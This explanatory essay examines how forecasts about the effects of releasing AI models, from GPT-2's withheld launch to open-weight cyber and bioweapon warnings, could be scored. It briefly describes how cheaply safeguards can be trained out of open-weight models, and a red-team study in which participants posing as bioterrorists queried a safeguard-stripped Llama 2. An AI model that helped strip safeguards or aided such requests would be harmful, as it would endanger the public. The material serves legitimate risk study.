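# Why predictions about the consequences of AI model releases are hard to score

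## What a release prediction is and what scoring it involves

A release prediction is a forecast of what will happen if an AI developer makes a model available to outsiders, or declines to. Developers make these forecasts when they explain a launch or justify holding one back, and critics, researchers and officials make them in response. The predicted effects may be harmful, such as more cyberattacks, or beneficial, such as cheaper software. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what later happened, under rules published beforehand. Weather forecasters do this every day, but it is much harder for AI releases, partly because the word "release" covers several quite different acts.

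### How developers release models

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set during training. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its 2019 model GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). To run a model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and does arithmetic on them with the weights. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can therefore run the model without the developer's help, and can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

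*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a scale of six levels, from fully closed systems to fully open ones, where the training data and other components are released along with the weights. For anyone predicting consequences, the most important distinction on this scale is between using a model and possessing it. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. People use the model through a website, or their own software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and they receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, people can download the weights themselves.

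In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, to give people time to study each one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 catalogue of safety measures, describes another sequence, in which the developer offers hosted access first and releases the weights later if it is confident that little risk remains. In a release to selected partners, only organisations chosen by the developer get access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

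One model can be in several of these states at once. In May 2019 anybody could download the two smaller versions of GPT-2, while OpenAI shared the two larger ones only with partners in AI and security. Whether OpenAI had "released GPT-2" by then depends on which size is meant and which outsiders needed to have access, so a forecast that doesn't specify both is ambiguous from the start.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after releasing it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. It could do this because every request passed through systems it controlled. Controlling access also lets a developer watch for misuse. Anthropic was keeping Fable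 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

None of this works once the weights are public. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists what the developer permanently loses: the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access, and withdraw the model. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model can still monitor its own customers, but a customer who objects can download a copy and run it privately. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

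A developer can let people use a model without possessing its weights only as long as the weights don't leak. Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked 12 days into the hosted phase. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) cites the 2023 online leak of a Meta language model to show how hard it is to control access to a model after release. Scorers should count an open-weight model's consequences from the day outsiders first had the weights, which may not be the announced release date.

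### Four kinds of prediction

People who argue about releases make at least four kinds of prediction. Here is an invented example of each:

- What a model can do: "An open-weight model released in 2027 will match the best closed model of three months earlier on AISI's cyber tests."
- What people will do with it: "Ransomware gangs will use that model to break into hospital networks."
- What follows for society: "Hospitals will lose more working days to ransomware in 2028 than in 2027."
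- What difference the release makes: "Hospitals will lose more working days to ransomware in 2028 than if the developer had kept the weights to itself."

Benefits fit the same mould. Put security teams in place of the gangs, and fewer lost days in place of more.

The evidence gets harder to obtain further down the list. A tester can settle the claim about capability by running the model. In mid-2026 AISI did this with two leading open-weight models and estimated that they were four to seven months behind frontier closed models. Settling the claim about use requires logs, forensic work or confessions. Hospital statistics could settle the claim about society, but not what caused the change. No record can directly settle the last claim, because it compares the world with one in which the release never happened, and somebody has to estimate that counterfactual.

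The usual terms for discussing the last kind of claim come from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, covering dangers from phishing to bioweapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the six studies wrong, only insufficient as evidence that open weights had increased the risk to society.

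A prediction can be right at one level and wrong at the next. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, used it to build a website that lets an attacker copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visits it. That is good evidence about capability. But an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site, and Nathan Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding the flaw is one of several steps.

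Public arguments often mix these levels, including one of Lambert's that he later examined. A few weeks earlier he had written that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview (capability), that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release (society), and that the world would therefore have been "more or less fine" if the Mythos weights had leaked in April (the difference a release makes). The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, because defenders had months between April and August to repair software, some of them using Mythos itself, and the world would have been less prepared for a leak in April. Lambert may still be right about April, but the lack of visible change by September isn't much evidence for it.

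The other side makes a similar argument. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that the company expected such abilities to spread and that they now have. Their tests support this claim about capability. They also credit the limited release of Mythos with giving defenders a head start, citing more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that its partners found with the model. That count doesn't show how many of those flaws the partners would have found after an ordinary launch, or how many attackers would have found first.

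### What makes a forecast scorable

In that earlier piece Lambert described the warnings about open-weight models as a falsifiable prediction that the current models would cause "substantial, not seen before AI harms". He thought it was on course to fail. Then, in what people in the industry called "Black October", disclosures of critical software flaws surged and more hacks were reported. By 30 October he was asking in public whether he had been wrong. He largely stood by his view, but conceded that he should have been more specific about what "fine" meant. The warnings were also not specific enough, because nobody had fixed how much harm would count as substantial or by when it had to appear.

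A scorable forecast fills these gaps by specifying an event, a deadline, a probability and a judge. With invented figures, the warning might then read: "There is a 20 percent probability that, before 1 September 2027, the US cybersecurity agency CISA will publicly report that attackers used GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital, power company or water utility for at least 24 hours."

A release prediction has to name an event clearly enough that two people who disagree about AI would read the same record and agree on whether it happened. "Chaos" is too vague, while a 24-hour shutdown is mostly clear enough. The prediction also needs a deadline. Without one, a prediction that hasn't come true could never be scored as wrong, because its author could always ask for another year.

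A warning that criminals "could" or "may" use a model to attack a hospital is compatible with any outcome. A forecaster who puts the chance at 20 percent can be scored, and her score will differor from that of someone who said 2 or 70 percent. But she still expects no such report four times in five, so neither a quiet year nor a single attack shows whether her estimate was right. It takes many forecasts to find out whether the things she rates at 20 percent happen about a fifth of the time, which is what forecasters mean by calibration.

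The judge resolves the forecast, or declares whether it came true, using resolution criteria, which are rules set before the outcome. These need to cover awkward cases, such as a hospital that was down for 20 hours or a CISA report that blames "an AI model" without naming one. In the example, the judge relies on CISA's public reports, so if attackers use GLM-5.3 and no investigator finds out, the forecast resolves as false. Strictly speaking, the forecast is about what CISA will publish. Most scorable forecasts about misuse are like this to some extent, and it is better for a forecaster to say so at the start.

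Even this version leaves out how much difference the release made, since the attackers might have managed just as well with another model. To predict that difference, a forecaster has to write a separate forecast and specify what the release is being compared with.

### Five questions

Old warnings almost never come in this form, so checking one takes some reconstruction. Five questions, in this order, do most of the work:

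1. What did the forecaster claim? The words may hold several claims of different kinds, and later retellings often swap one for another.
2. Did its condition come about? Many warnings are conditional forecasts, which apply only if, say, models reach a certain ability. If they don't reach it, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong.
3. What happened? Someone has to count the incidents, including those that victims hide or report years late. Open weights make this worse, because misuse of such models is harder to trace, a finding of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that IISD, a policy institute, picks out in its summary.
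4. Would it have happened anyway? Only claims about the difference a release makes strictly require an answer, but those are usually the claims that people care about.
5. What does the score show? A good score on one forecast may be luck, and a good score on capability forecasts says little about a person's judgement of social effects.

Scoring in this order saves effort because it avoids counting incidents for void forecasts and estimating counterfactuals for claims nobody made.

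People who went straight to a verdict on GPT-2 reached different ones. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model over "concerns about malicious applications", and it is now remembered for calling the model too dangerous to release. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes the episode as close to a false alarm, since the full model came out that November "after the feared harms never materialized". Five years later Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and went on to co-found Anthropic, thought the concerns were right but early. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes, Clark likens people who forecast AI risks to traders who have the right idea about the future but get the timing wrong.

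Both verdicts are defensible because they rest on different readings of the first question. The false-alarm verdict is stronger if the claim was that GPT-2 itself would do serious damage within months of its release. But an uneventful 2019 is only weak evidence against the claim that language models in general would one day produce spam and fake news on a large scale. OpenAI's post supports both readings and gives no date or probability for either.

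People use these verdicts in later disputes. They have a reason to dismiss a developer that withholds a model today if they consider the GPT-2 warnings a false alarm, and to defer to it if they consider them early but correct. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, The Decoder recalled that the industry had scoffed at OpenAI seven years before, but argued that this time there was "real evidence on the table", in the form of thousands of software vulnerabilities. By September, Fasano and colleagues were opening their criticism of GLM-5.3 by citing Anthropic's April expectation that such abilities would spread, which had by then been fulfilled.

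## Turning public warnings and promises into claims that can be checked

To choose between the two verdicts on GPT-2, false alarm or right but early, a scorer has to go back to the words of February 2019. The relevant passage is short. OpenAI could "imagine" people using such models for malicious purposes, and it listed four:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
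- automating the production of abusive or faked content for social media
- automating the production of spam and of phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money

OpenAI added that there might be "other applications we can't yet anticipate". A scorer has to ignore that part, since any later misuse would fit it. The four listed uses are more specific, but OpenAI left out most of what a scorable forecast needs.

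### What OpenAI left open

The announcement contains no date, but Clark gave one the same day in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). He thought that people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda after it had matured for "one or two years". This helps a little, but it is one person's remark to a reporter, and it only estimates when misuse would become practical. People might start that year or ten years later.

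The verbs are the only hint of a probability. OpenAI wrote that it "can anticipate" good uses, such as writing assistants, and that it "can also imagine" the bad ones. OpenAI may have thought the good uses were more likely, but readers can't tell by how much.

OpenAI said it was withholding the model because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale". That phrase is the only indication of how much misuse OpenAI had in mind. A single gang sending a million emails might meet it, or it might require a noticeable share of the world's spam.

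It is also unclear which model the warning was about. OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and in May 2019 it compared the misuse risks of different sizes of GPT-2, which suggests that it was worried about the model it had. But the list refers to "these models", and in August OpenAI wrote that the issues with large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". Five years later, in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark recalled that he and his colleagues had looked at GPT-2 and seen all the larger successors that somebody could build. He also wrote that they had thought the misuses "imminent". They were probably worried about both GPT-2 and its successors, and had no need to separate the two worries because both were reasons to withhold GPT-2.

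### One list, three readings

Whoever scores the list has to fill these gaps, and the choices largely decide the result.

If the claim is that people would eventually use language models for all four purposes, OpenAI was right. Clark concluded in 2024 that "everything we listed here happened". But without a deadline, the claim could hardly have failed. It also covers language models in general, so it doesn't help anyone judge the decision to hold back this particular model.

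If the claim is instead about how GPT-2 itself would be used within a year, OpenAI was very probably wrong. A fair scorer would start the year in November 2019, when OpenAI published the full model, because the public had only smaller versions for the nine months from February. Clark writes that the listed uses came about mostly with much better systems, far later. That allows for some GPT-2 spam, and OpenAI's report of no strong evidence of misuse came out with the full model, so it doesn't cover the year in question. Still, if people had used GPT-2 for fakery on a large scale, Clark would probably have mentioned it.

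Even here, a scorer who reads the wording literally could get a different answer for one item. On the day of the announcement, MIT Technology Review printed a fake news report that GPT-2 had written when given the opening words. It said that Russia had declared war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fired a missile. If a single misleading article is enough, the first item on the list came true before the public could misuse the full model. To avoid this, the scorer has to add the requirement that somebody used the article to deceive people.

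If the claim is that releasing GPT-2 would make fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam materially worse, nobody knows whether it came true. Two remarks from 2019 suggest that the difference was small. OpenAI conceded that some other researchers could reproduce and publish its results, and Richard Socher, then chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people can easily create fake news without AI. But neither remark is a measurement, and Socher's doesn't address OpenAI's point that the technology was making fake content cheaper to produce. The claim also needs a number in place of "materially". One scorer might count a 1 percent increase in spam as material while another might require 20 percent, so they could agree on every fact and still disagree about the verdict.

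So a person who already favours a verdict can reach it by choosing the reading that supports it. The best protection is to write out all the plausible readings, with the evidence that would settle each, before looking anything up, and then to publish the result for each reading. It is too late to do this properly for GPT-2, because everyone who scores it already knows what happened.

### Does a late and milder harm count as a hit?

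Clark is more self-critical in his retrospective than "everything happened" suggests. He writes that the misuses came later than OpenAI had expected and, at least by 2024, were less significant. People were using AI for the malicious purposes on the list, "but the internet still has integrity". The most disruptive use of language models was probably producing low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed.

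He says he and his colleagues erred by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, meaning a group as skilled and well funded as their own. Few such groups exist. The misuse spread once products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use, and he saw the same pattern with image generators. Having to name the likely culprits and the tools they would need makes a forecaster more likely to notice this problem in advance.

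The list can reasonably be counted as a successful prediction, since all four uses appeared within about five years. OpenAI also did well compared with its critics. By Clark's account, many people in 2019 dismissed the warning as odd marketing for a trinket, or as the work of young people who didn't understand the world. The argument against this is that all four uses were fairly easy to predict. Spam, impersonation and fake news were already thriving in 2019, and it took no great foresight to guess that the people behind them would use a machine that writes text.

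It is debatable whether OpenAI missed the low-grade content. A website might fill its pages with machine-written articles, many of them false, to earn money from advertising. It would misinform its readers as much as a propaganda site would, so a scorer who judges by effects could count its content as misleading news articles. Clark judges by motive and counts such content as something new. The original wording supports him, because OpenAI introduced the list as one of "malicious purposes".

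It makes more sense to score the parts of OpenAI's warning separately than to average them. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse, but wrong about how soon they would come and, as far as Clark could tell in 2024, how bad they would be. The timing matters most for judging what OpenAI did, because it used the warning to justify holding back one particular model for nine months, and a correct forecast about the systems of 2023 is a weak reason for that. Clark comes close to saying this himself. He thinks people in his field have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive, at what scale and how severe they will be, and that this is "a big problem" when they use imagined risks to justify present policies.

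All of this relies heavily on Clark's account. He co-wrote the 2019 announcement, so he is judging his own work, and he gives no figures and names no incidents. His readiness to admit mistakes makes him more credible, but in the same essay he argues against licences for AI developers and other strict rules, and past overestimates of risk help that argument. A scorer who has data on spam or fake accounts should prefer it to his informed opinion.

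### Words that hide the odds

Expressions like "can imagine" have troubled intelligence analysts for decades. Sherman Kent describes how he discovered the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an article he wrote for the CIA in the 1960s. In March 1951 he was on the board that drafted the US government's official intelligence forecasts, and it concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

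Kent then asked the same question of his colleagues on the board, all of whom had agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 percent and the highest about 80, and the rest fell in between. This was only one phrase and one small group, but the members should have agreed more closely than most people would, because they had just worked on the text together. David Wark later surveyed intelligence analysts and found, as he reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, that they generally agreed on "probable" and some of its equivalents but disagreed a lot about other expressions.

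Scoring is pointless when readers interpret the same phrase so differently. Suppose a forecaster calls ten events "a serious possibility" and three of them happen. A reader who took the phrase to mean 20 percent expected two and will think her slightly too relaxed, while a reader who took it to mean 80 percent expected eight and will think her an alarmist. Both readers have the same forecasts and outcomes, and nothing in the record can show which of them is right.

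To remedy this, Kent made a chart that tied a few phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. "Probably not", at 30 percent, and "almost certainly not", at 7 percent, were below "chances about even". He had first tried eleven grades but found that neither the evidence nor the language could support such fine distinctions.

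Kent gave no number for "possible". He used it for everything between impossible and certain, and he listed "may", "might", "could" and "conceivable" as synonyms. By Kent's chart, OpenAI told its readers in 2019 only that the four misuses were neither impossible nor certain. Clark's remark that people "could" use the technology for propaganda is just as vague.

The chart never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that a writer on such subjects can convey a general impression at best, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". He gave up trying to have the chart printed in every estimate and nagged people one at a time instead.

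### Grading old forecasts by the hundred

Researchers who grade large collections of old forecasts run into all these gaps at once and need fixed rules for dealing with them. In 2022 Arb Research, a small research firm, graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work to find out whether thoughtful people who were not famous for accurate forecasts could say anything useful about the distant future.

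As Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes it, Arb gathered about a third of the writers' nonfiction and left out the novels. Its staff searched the texts for predictions and worked with contractors to mark each one as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous/near-miss". They also rated difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Arb paid five dollars for every entry that it changed after a reader spotted a mistake. For predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, the results were:

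| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 |

Karnofsky leaves out unclear cases when he calculates success rates. That method gives a combined rate of 44 percent for the three writers. Counting the 69 unclear cases as failures lowers the rate to 37 percent, and counting them as successes raises it to 52 percent. Two scorers could therefore classify every prediction the same way and still report rates 15 points apart.

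Those 69 cases are 15 percent of the total, but that isn't the share of predictions too vague to grade. Some are near misses, which may have been clear but wrong. The total of 458 also includes only statements that Arb recognised as predictions and thought it could resolve, and nobody counted the passages that were too vague to be included.

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally used the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. This is a sensible way to get a large sample, but it means the graders supplied part of what they were grading. Karnofsky also reports a much stricter selection of 25 difficult predictions that were purely about technology and had a definite date. Eleven were correct, seven were incorrect, and seven were ambiguous or near misses, so a date alone does not make a prediction clear.

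Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied stricter rules when selecting forecasts. Her team at Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy, took forecasts from 16 government, industry and think-tank documents, accepting only those with a clear time frame of at least ten years, specific wording and an identifiable method. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period either side of the predicted date. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

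They extracted 769 forecasts and rejected only eight, for making causal claims or using words like "perhaps". They rejected so few because they had already screened for vagueness while reading. Verifying these clearly worded forecasts was the larger problem. They verified 435 of the remaining 761, and for the rest they lacked either the time or good enough information about what had happened.

Arb's method would have assigned a date to OpenAI's list and, if Clark is right, counted four correct predictions, though probably with low marks for difficulty. Mullins would have excluded the list because it has no time frame. If a scorer uses the longer end of Clark's "one or two years", the 30 percent margin covers roughly July 2020 to September 2021. The list may well then pass as a claim about ability, since OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-3 in mid-2020, but by Clark's own account it fails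 as a claim about widespread misuse.

Even the number of predictions in a text depends on who is counting. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tried to get language models to repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 6 predictions in one run and as many as 17 in another, although he had set it to be as repeatable as possible. A later model, o1, found between 12 and 17. In one typical run of his final method, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those received the same score. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, which makes the agreement look a little better than it is. Newer models may be more consistent, but people have the same difficulty. A reader could easily count six predictions in OpenAI's four bullet points by separating abusive content from faked content and spam from phishing.

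### Turning promises into measures

OpenAI's announcement also listed benefits: writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, better speech recognition, and translation that a model learns without translated examples. Clark's statement that "everything we listed here happened" covers these too. ChatGPT is a more capable dialogue agent than anything from 2018. But here too, people mostly got the benefits from later, better systems. Anyone who calls the warnings a false alarm because GPT-2 itself did little damage should, by the same standard, say that the promises weren't kept.

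Developers have made larger promises since, particularly when they publish weights. When Meta released the Llama 3.1 family of open-weight models in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an accompanying letter that developers could run the largest one for roughly half the cost of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. He also expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025. That prediction is easy to check once someone chooses a test, and closed models stayed ahead on the main public rankings in 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and said they would lower barriers for emerging markets and smaller organisations.

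The table turns three such promises into measures. The thresholds are invented, and a developer could reasonably choose others.

| Promise | A measure that could fail | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2019: publishing the full GPT-2 will help people detect text it has written | A detector built with the weights catches at least 10 percentage points more GPT-2 text than one built from samples alone, with equally few false alarms | Whether anyone uses the detector |
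| Meta, July 2024: the largest Llama 3.1 model costs about half as much to run as GPT-4o | On a fixed set of tasks, the cost per correct answer, including hardware and staff, is at most 60 percent of GPT-4o's | Whether users would otherwise have paid for GPT-4o |
| OpenAI, August 2025: gpt-oss will lower barriers for smaller organisations in emerging markets | By August 2027, at least 5 percent of firms with under 50 staff in three named countries use it weekly and had never paid for an AI model before | Whether another open-weight model would have served them as well |

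The comparison with samples in the first row is realistic. By May 2019 OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each GPT-2 model at each setting, including the models it was still withholding, so that researchers could study detection. Publishing the weights helped those researchers only as far as they could do more with the weights than with the samples.

Developers rarely report figures like these. They more often quote download counts, which are easy to collect but only measure how many times computers have fetched a file. One company's automated systems may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a single copy can run a service with a million users. Downloads can show whether interest in a model is rising or fading, but not what people did with it or whether they found it useful.

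Derivative models, which are versions that other people have fine-tuned and shared, are better evidence because they show that outsiders did something that usually requires the weights. But many are abandoned experiments, and a company that has built something valuable on an open-weight model has good reason to keep its work private.

Prices are a closer measure of what users gain, but they tend to fall even without a new release. By Clark's rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would have cost about $250 in 2024, thanks to better hardware and methods. Anyone who released a similar model between those years could have claimed credit for the drop. How much a release saves a user also depends on what else was available. A firm that pays $100,000 a year for a closed model and switches to a new open-weight one at half the price saves $50,000 a year. But if it could already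 have run an older open-weight model for $55,000, only $5,000 of that saving is due to the new release.

Published research leaves the best records, because papers have dates and usually name the models they used. To measure the benefit of open weights, a scorer should count the papers whose experiments needed access to the weights, for example to examine or alter the inside of the model. Researchers who only typed in questions and recorded the answers could usually have used a hosted model instead. Even a careful count measures the amount of research rather than its value, because it gives a useless paper the same weight as a medical advance.

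All four figures are mainly evidence of take-up. Measuring the benefit a release adds, the counterpart of marginal risk, requires comparing users with similar people who didn't get the model. For instance, a developer could invite small firms to apply for help setting up gpt-oss, help a random half of them, and compare the two halves' costs and sales a year later.

### Why benefits are harder to count than harms

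Suppose an open-weight model saves ten million people five minutes a week, which adds up to more than 40 million hours a year. Nobody reports saving five minutes, and most of these people won't know which model their software runs on. If attackers use the same model to shut down one hospital for a day, patients, police, insurers and reporters will want to know what happened. Somebody will probably enter the case in one of the public databases of AI incidents, whereas no comparable database exists for time saved.

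Some benefits can't leave a record even in principle. When a security team uses an open-weight model to find and fix a flaw, the attack prevented by the fix never happens.

Developers are therefore the main source of information about benefits, and they have a stake in what it shows. In its May 2019 update, OpenAI said it was "excited to see so many positive uses" of the smallest GPT-2 model and hoped the next larger one would bring more. It gave no number, so no one could later check whether the larger model had done so. Claims about the whole economy are no easier to check. Forecasts about the economy were less accurate than those on any other subject Mullins examined, although the forecasts she studied were made at least ten years ahead.

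OpenAI suggested a remedy in 2019, when it urged governments to monitor AI's effects on society more systematically. Clark had forgotten this passage by 2024, but when he reread it, it was the part he was still confident about. If governments took up the idea, they would need to survey ordinary users as well as collect incident reports, because otherwise the official record would consist almost entirely of harms.

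### When vagueness is honest

OpenAI had good reasons to be vague in February 2019. Hardly anyone outside the company had used GPT-2, there was no history of misuse to extrapolate from, and any percentage it gave would have been made up. OpenAI also wrote that it was "not sure" that withholding the model was the right decision.

Kent loved numbers, but he accepted that some warnings can't include them. He writes that in many of the most important cases an analyst knows only that an event is neither certain nor impossible. He says she should then call it possible, without hinting at odds she doesn't have, so that her readers can prepare for it. He adds that analysts should save the word for things that matter, because readers stop listening if they hear it too often.

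Requiring numbers can also narrow what people warn about. If OpenAI had been allowed to publish only measurable forecasts, it would have picked something like the volume of spam, because email companies already track that. A broad warning at least encourages people to watch for things nobody has thought of measuring, such as the low-grade content Clark describes.

This is a good reason to issue a vague warning, but not to claim credit for it later. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of them accurate. The experts agreed most about plain forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least about ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques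 for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but they also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. After weighing milder readings, Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. They could have avoided blame for the failed estimates, which included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives, by calling the book speculation, but then they could not have taken credit for the satellites.

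A forecaster who can't give odds can still say what she will look for and when. OpenAI partly did this with GPT-2, without stating any probabilities. In February 2019 it promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In August it said that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a finding by one of its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version it had just published, might change that plan. It didn't say how much malicious use would be enough, but outsiders then knew which model to watch, for how long, and what OpenAI might do if the misuse appeared.

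## Warnings that depended on future capabilities

OpenAI's 2019 warning was hard to score partly because it covered both GPT-2 and models that nobody had built yet. Many later warnings about open weights cover only future models. They are conditional predictions that a certain harm will become likely if a model reaches a certain ability and its developer releases the weights.

Such a warning applies only if a model reaches the ability and its developer lets people download the weights. Otherwise it is void, and neither harm nor the lack of harm counts for or against the warning.

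A harmless model that lacks a capability neither confirms nor refutes a warning about models that have it. Similarly, if an engineer warns that 40-tonne lorries would probably make a bridge collapse, but only cars cross it for the next ten years, nobody learns whether she was right.

In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. Forecasters can't use that rule, because anyone could build a perfect record by predicting terrible results from things that never happen. But if such warnings are treated as void, a forecaster gets no credit for accuracy even when the warning was useful. For example, a town may ban heavy lorries on an engineer's advice, or a developer may keep a model's weights private because of a warning about releasing them.

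*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an online essay, states its prediction more fully than most. It estimates that if developers release open-weight models capable of "significantly helping amateurs" with biological weapons, there will be around 100,000 more deaths a year than in a world where no such weights are public and closed models have good safeguards. That figure is an average over many quiet years and a few terrible ones. It rests mostly on a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by the essay's count killed around 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1 percent a year would give 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 takes about 0.33 percent, so the essay's "somewhat more than 0.1%" is a loose fit. Readers can check this arithmetic, but the warning still needs a test that shows when a model helps amateurs "significantly".

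### The experiment with Llama 2

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave an early and much disputed warning of this kind in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models ...*, a paper on whether open weights would help people obtain pandemic viruses. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in biology, and asked them to play bioterrorists trying to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The participants spent one to three hours questioning the ordinary version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and a version called "Spicy", which outside developers had trained to ignore its safeguards.

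The participants had to be open about their murderous intentions because Gopal and colleagues wanted to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, and they expected the ordinary Llama 2 to refuse consistently only if the request was blatant. The ordinary model almost always refused, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help.

No participant gathered enough information for a complete plan, though one came very close. The researchers had a checklist of what a plan would need, and when they asked the Spicy model about the items participants had missed, they got the information each time. But unlike a beginner, they already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer.

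From this they concluded that, although current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good, "Future models will." The prediction is unqualified, but it gives no date and no way to recognise when a model has crossed the threshold.

The paper offers good evidence for the part of its warning about release, because training the safeguards out of Llama 2 cost about $200, while training the model cost millions. The part about ability is extrapolated from a model that wasn't good enough to do what the paper warned about.

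### What the critics found missing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* included this paper among the seven it graded. It found no comparison with what people could learn from the internet, and no analysis of how capabilities would evolve.

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by a blogger who writes as 1a3orn, argues that anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models because of bioweapons should show that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making such weapons. If some practical obstacle accounts for 99.9 percent of the difficulty, even a model that teaches perfectly removes only the other 0.1 percent.

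Gopal and colleagues argued that models make information quicker to find and understand, and that people are more likely to try something that looks feasible. They didn't claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere. 1a3orn answered by rewriting their paragraph as a warning about search engines, set in an imaginary world where Google arrived only in 2020. The rewritten warning sounds just as plausible, yet few people would ban search engines because of it. The parody shows that the argument is incomplete without an estimate of how much easier the model makes the task.

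1a3orn also complained that the experiment was irrelevant if the claim was about future models. This is mostly right, and it applies to the missing comparison as well. If a second group had used only a search engine and done just as well as the first, that would have shown that Llama 2 hadn't reached the dangerous ability, which the researchers more or less conceded anyway. But it wouldn't have weakened the warning about Llama 2's successors.

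A comparison group would also have let other researchers repeat the experiment with each new model and see whether the gap between the groups grew. Without one, the 2023 result provides no baseline for later models.

### How the condition gets lost

News coverage soon dropped the word "future". The Decoder opened its article *Open-source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds* by saying that releasing the weights of models "such as Meta's Llama 2" can give malicious people easier access to dangerous viruses. A reader would conclude that Meta had already done something dangerous, although the researchers thought that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold.

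The paper made it easy to mistake its warning about future models for a claim about current ones. Its one-paragraph summary began with Llama 2 helping people to plan, and the admission about current models came near the end. The original title referred to "large language models". The November 2023 revision, which followed the first wave of criticism, changed this to "future large language models".

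When people leave out the warning's condition about future capabilities, both sides can score the wrong claim. A sceptic calls the warning false because no terrorist has used Llama 2 to start a pandemic. A supporter says the experiment proved it because the Spicy model helped participants. Both are citing models that lack the capability the warning depended on.

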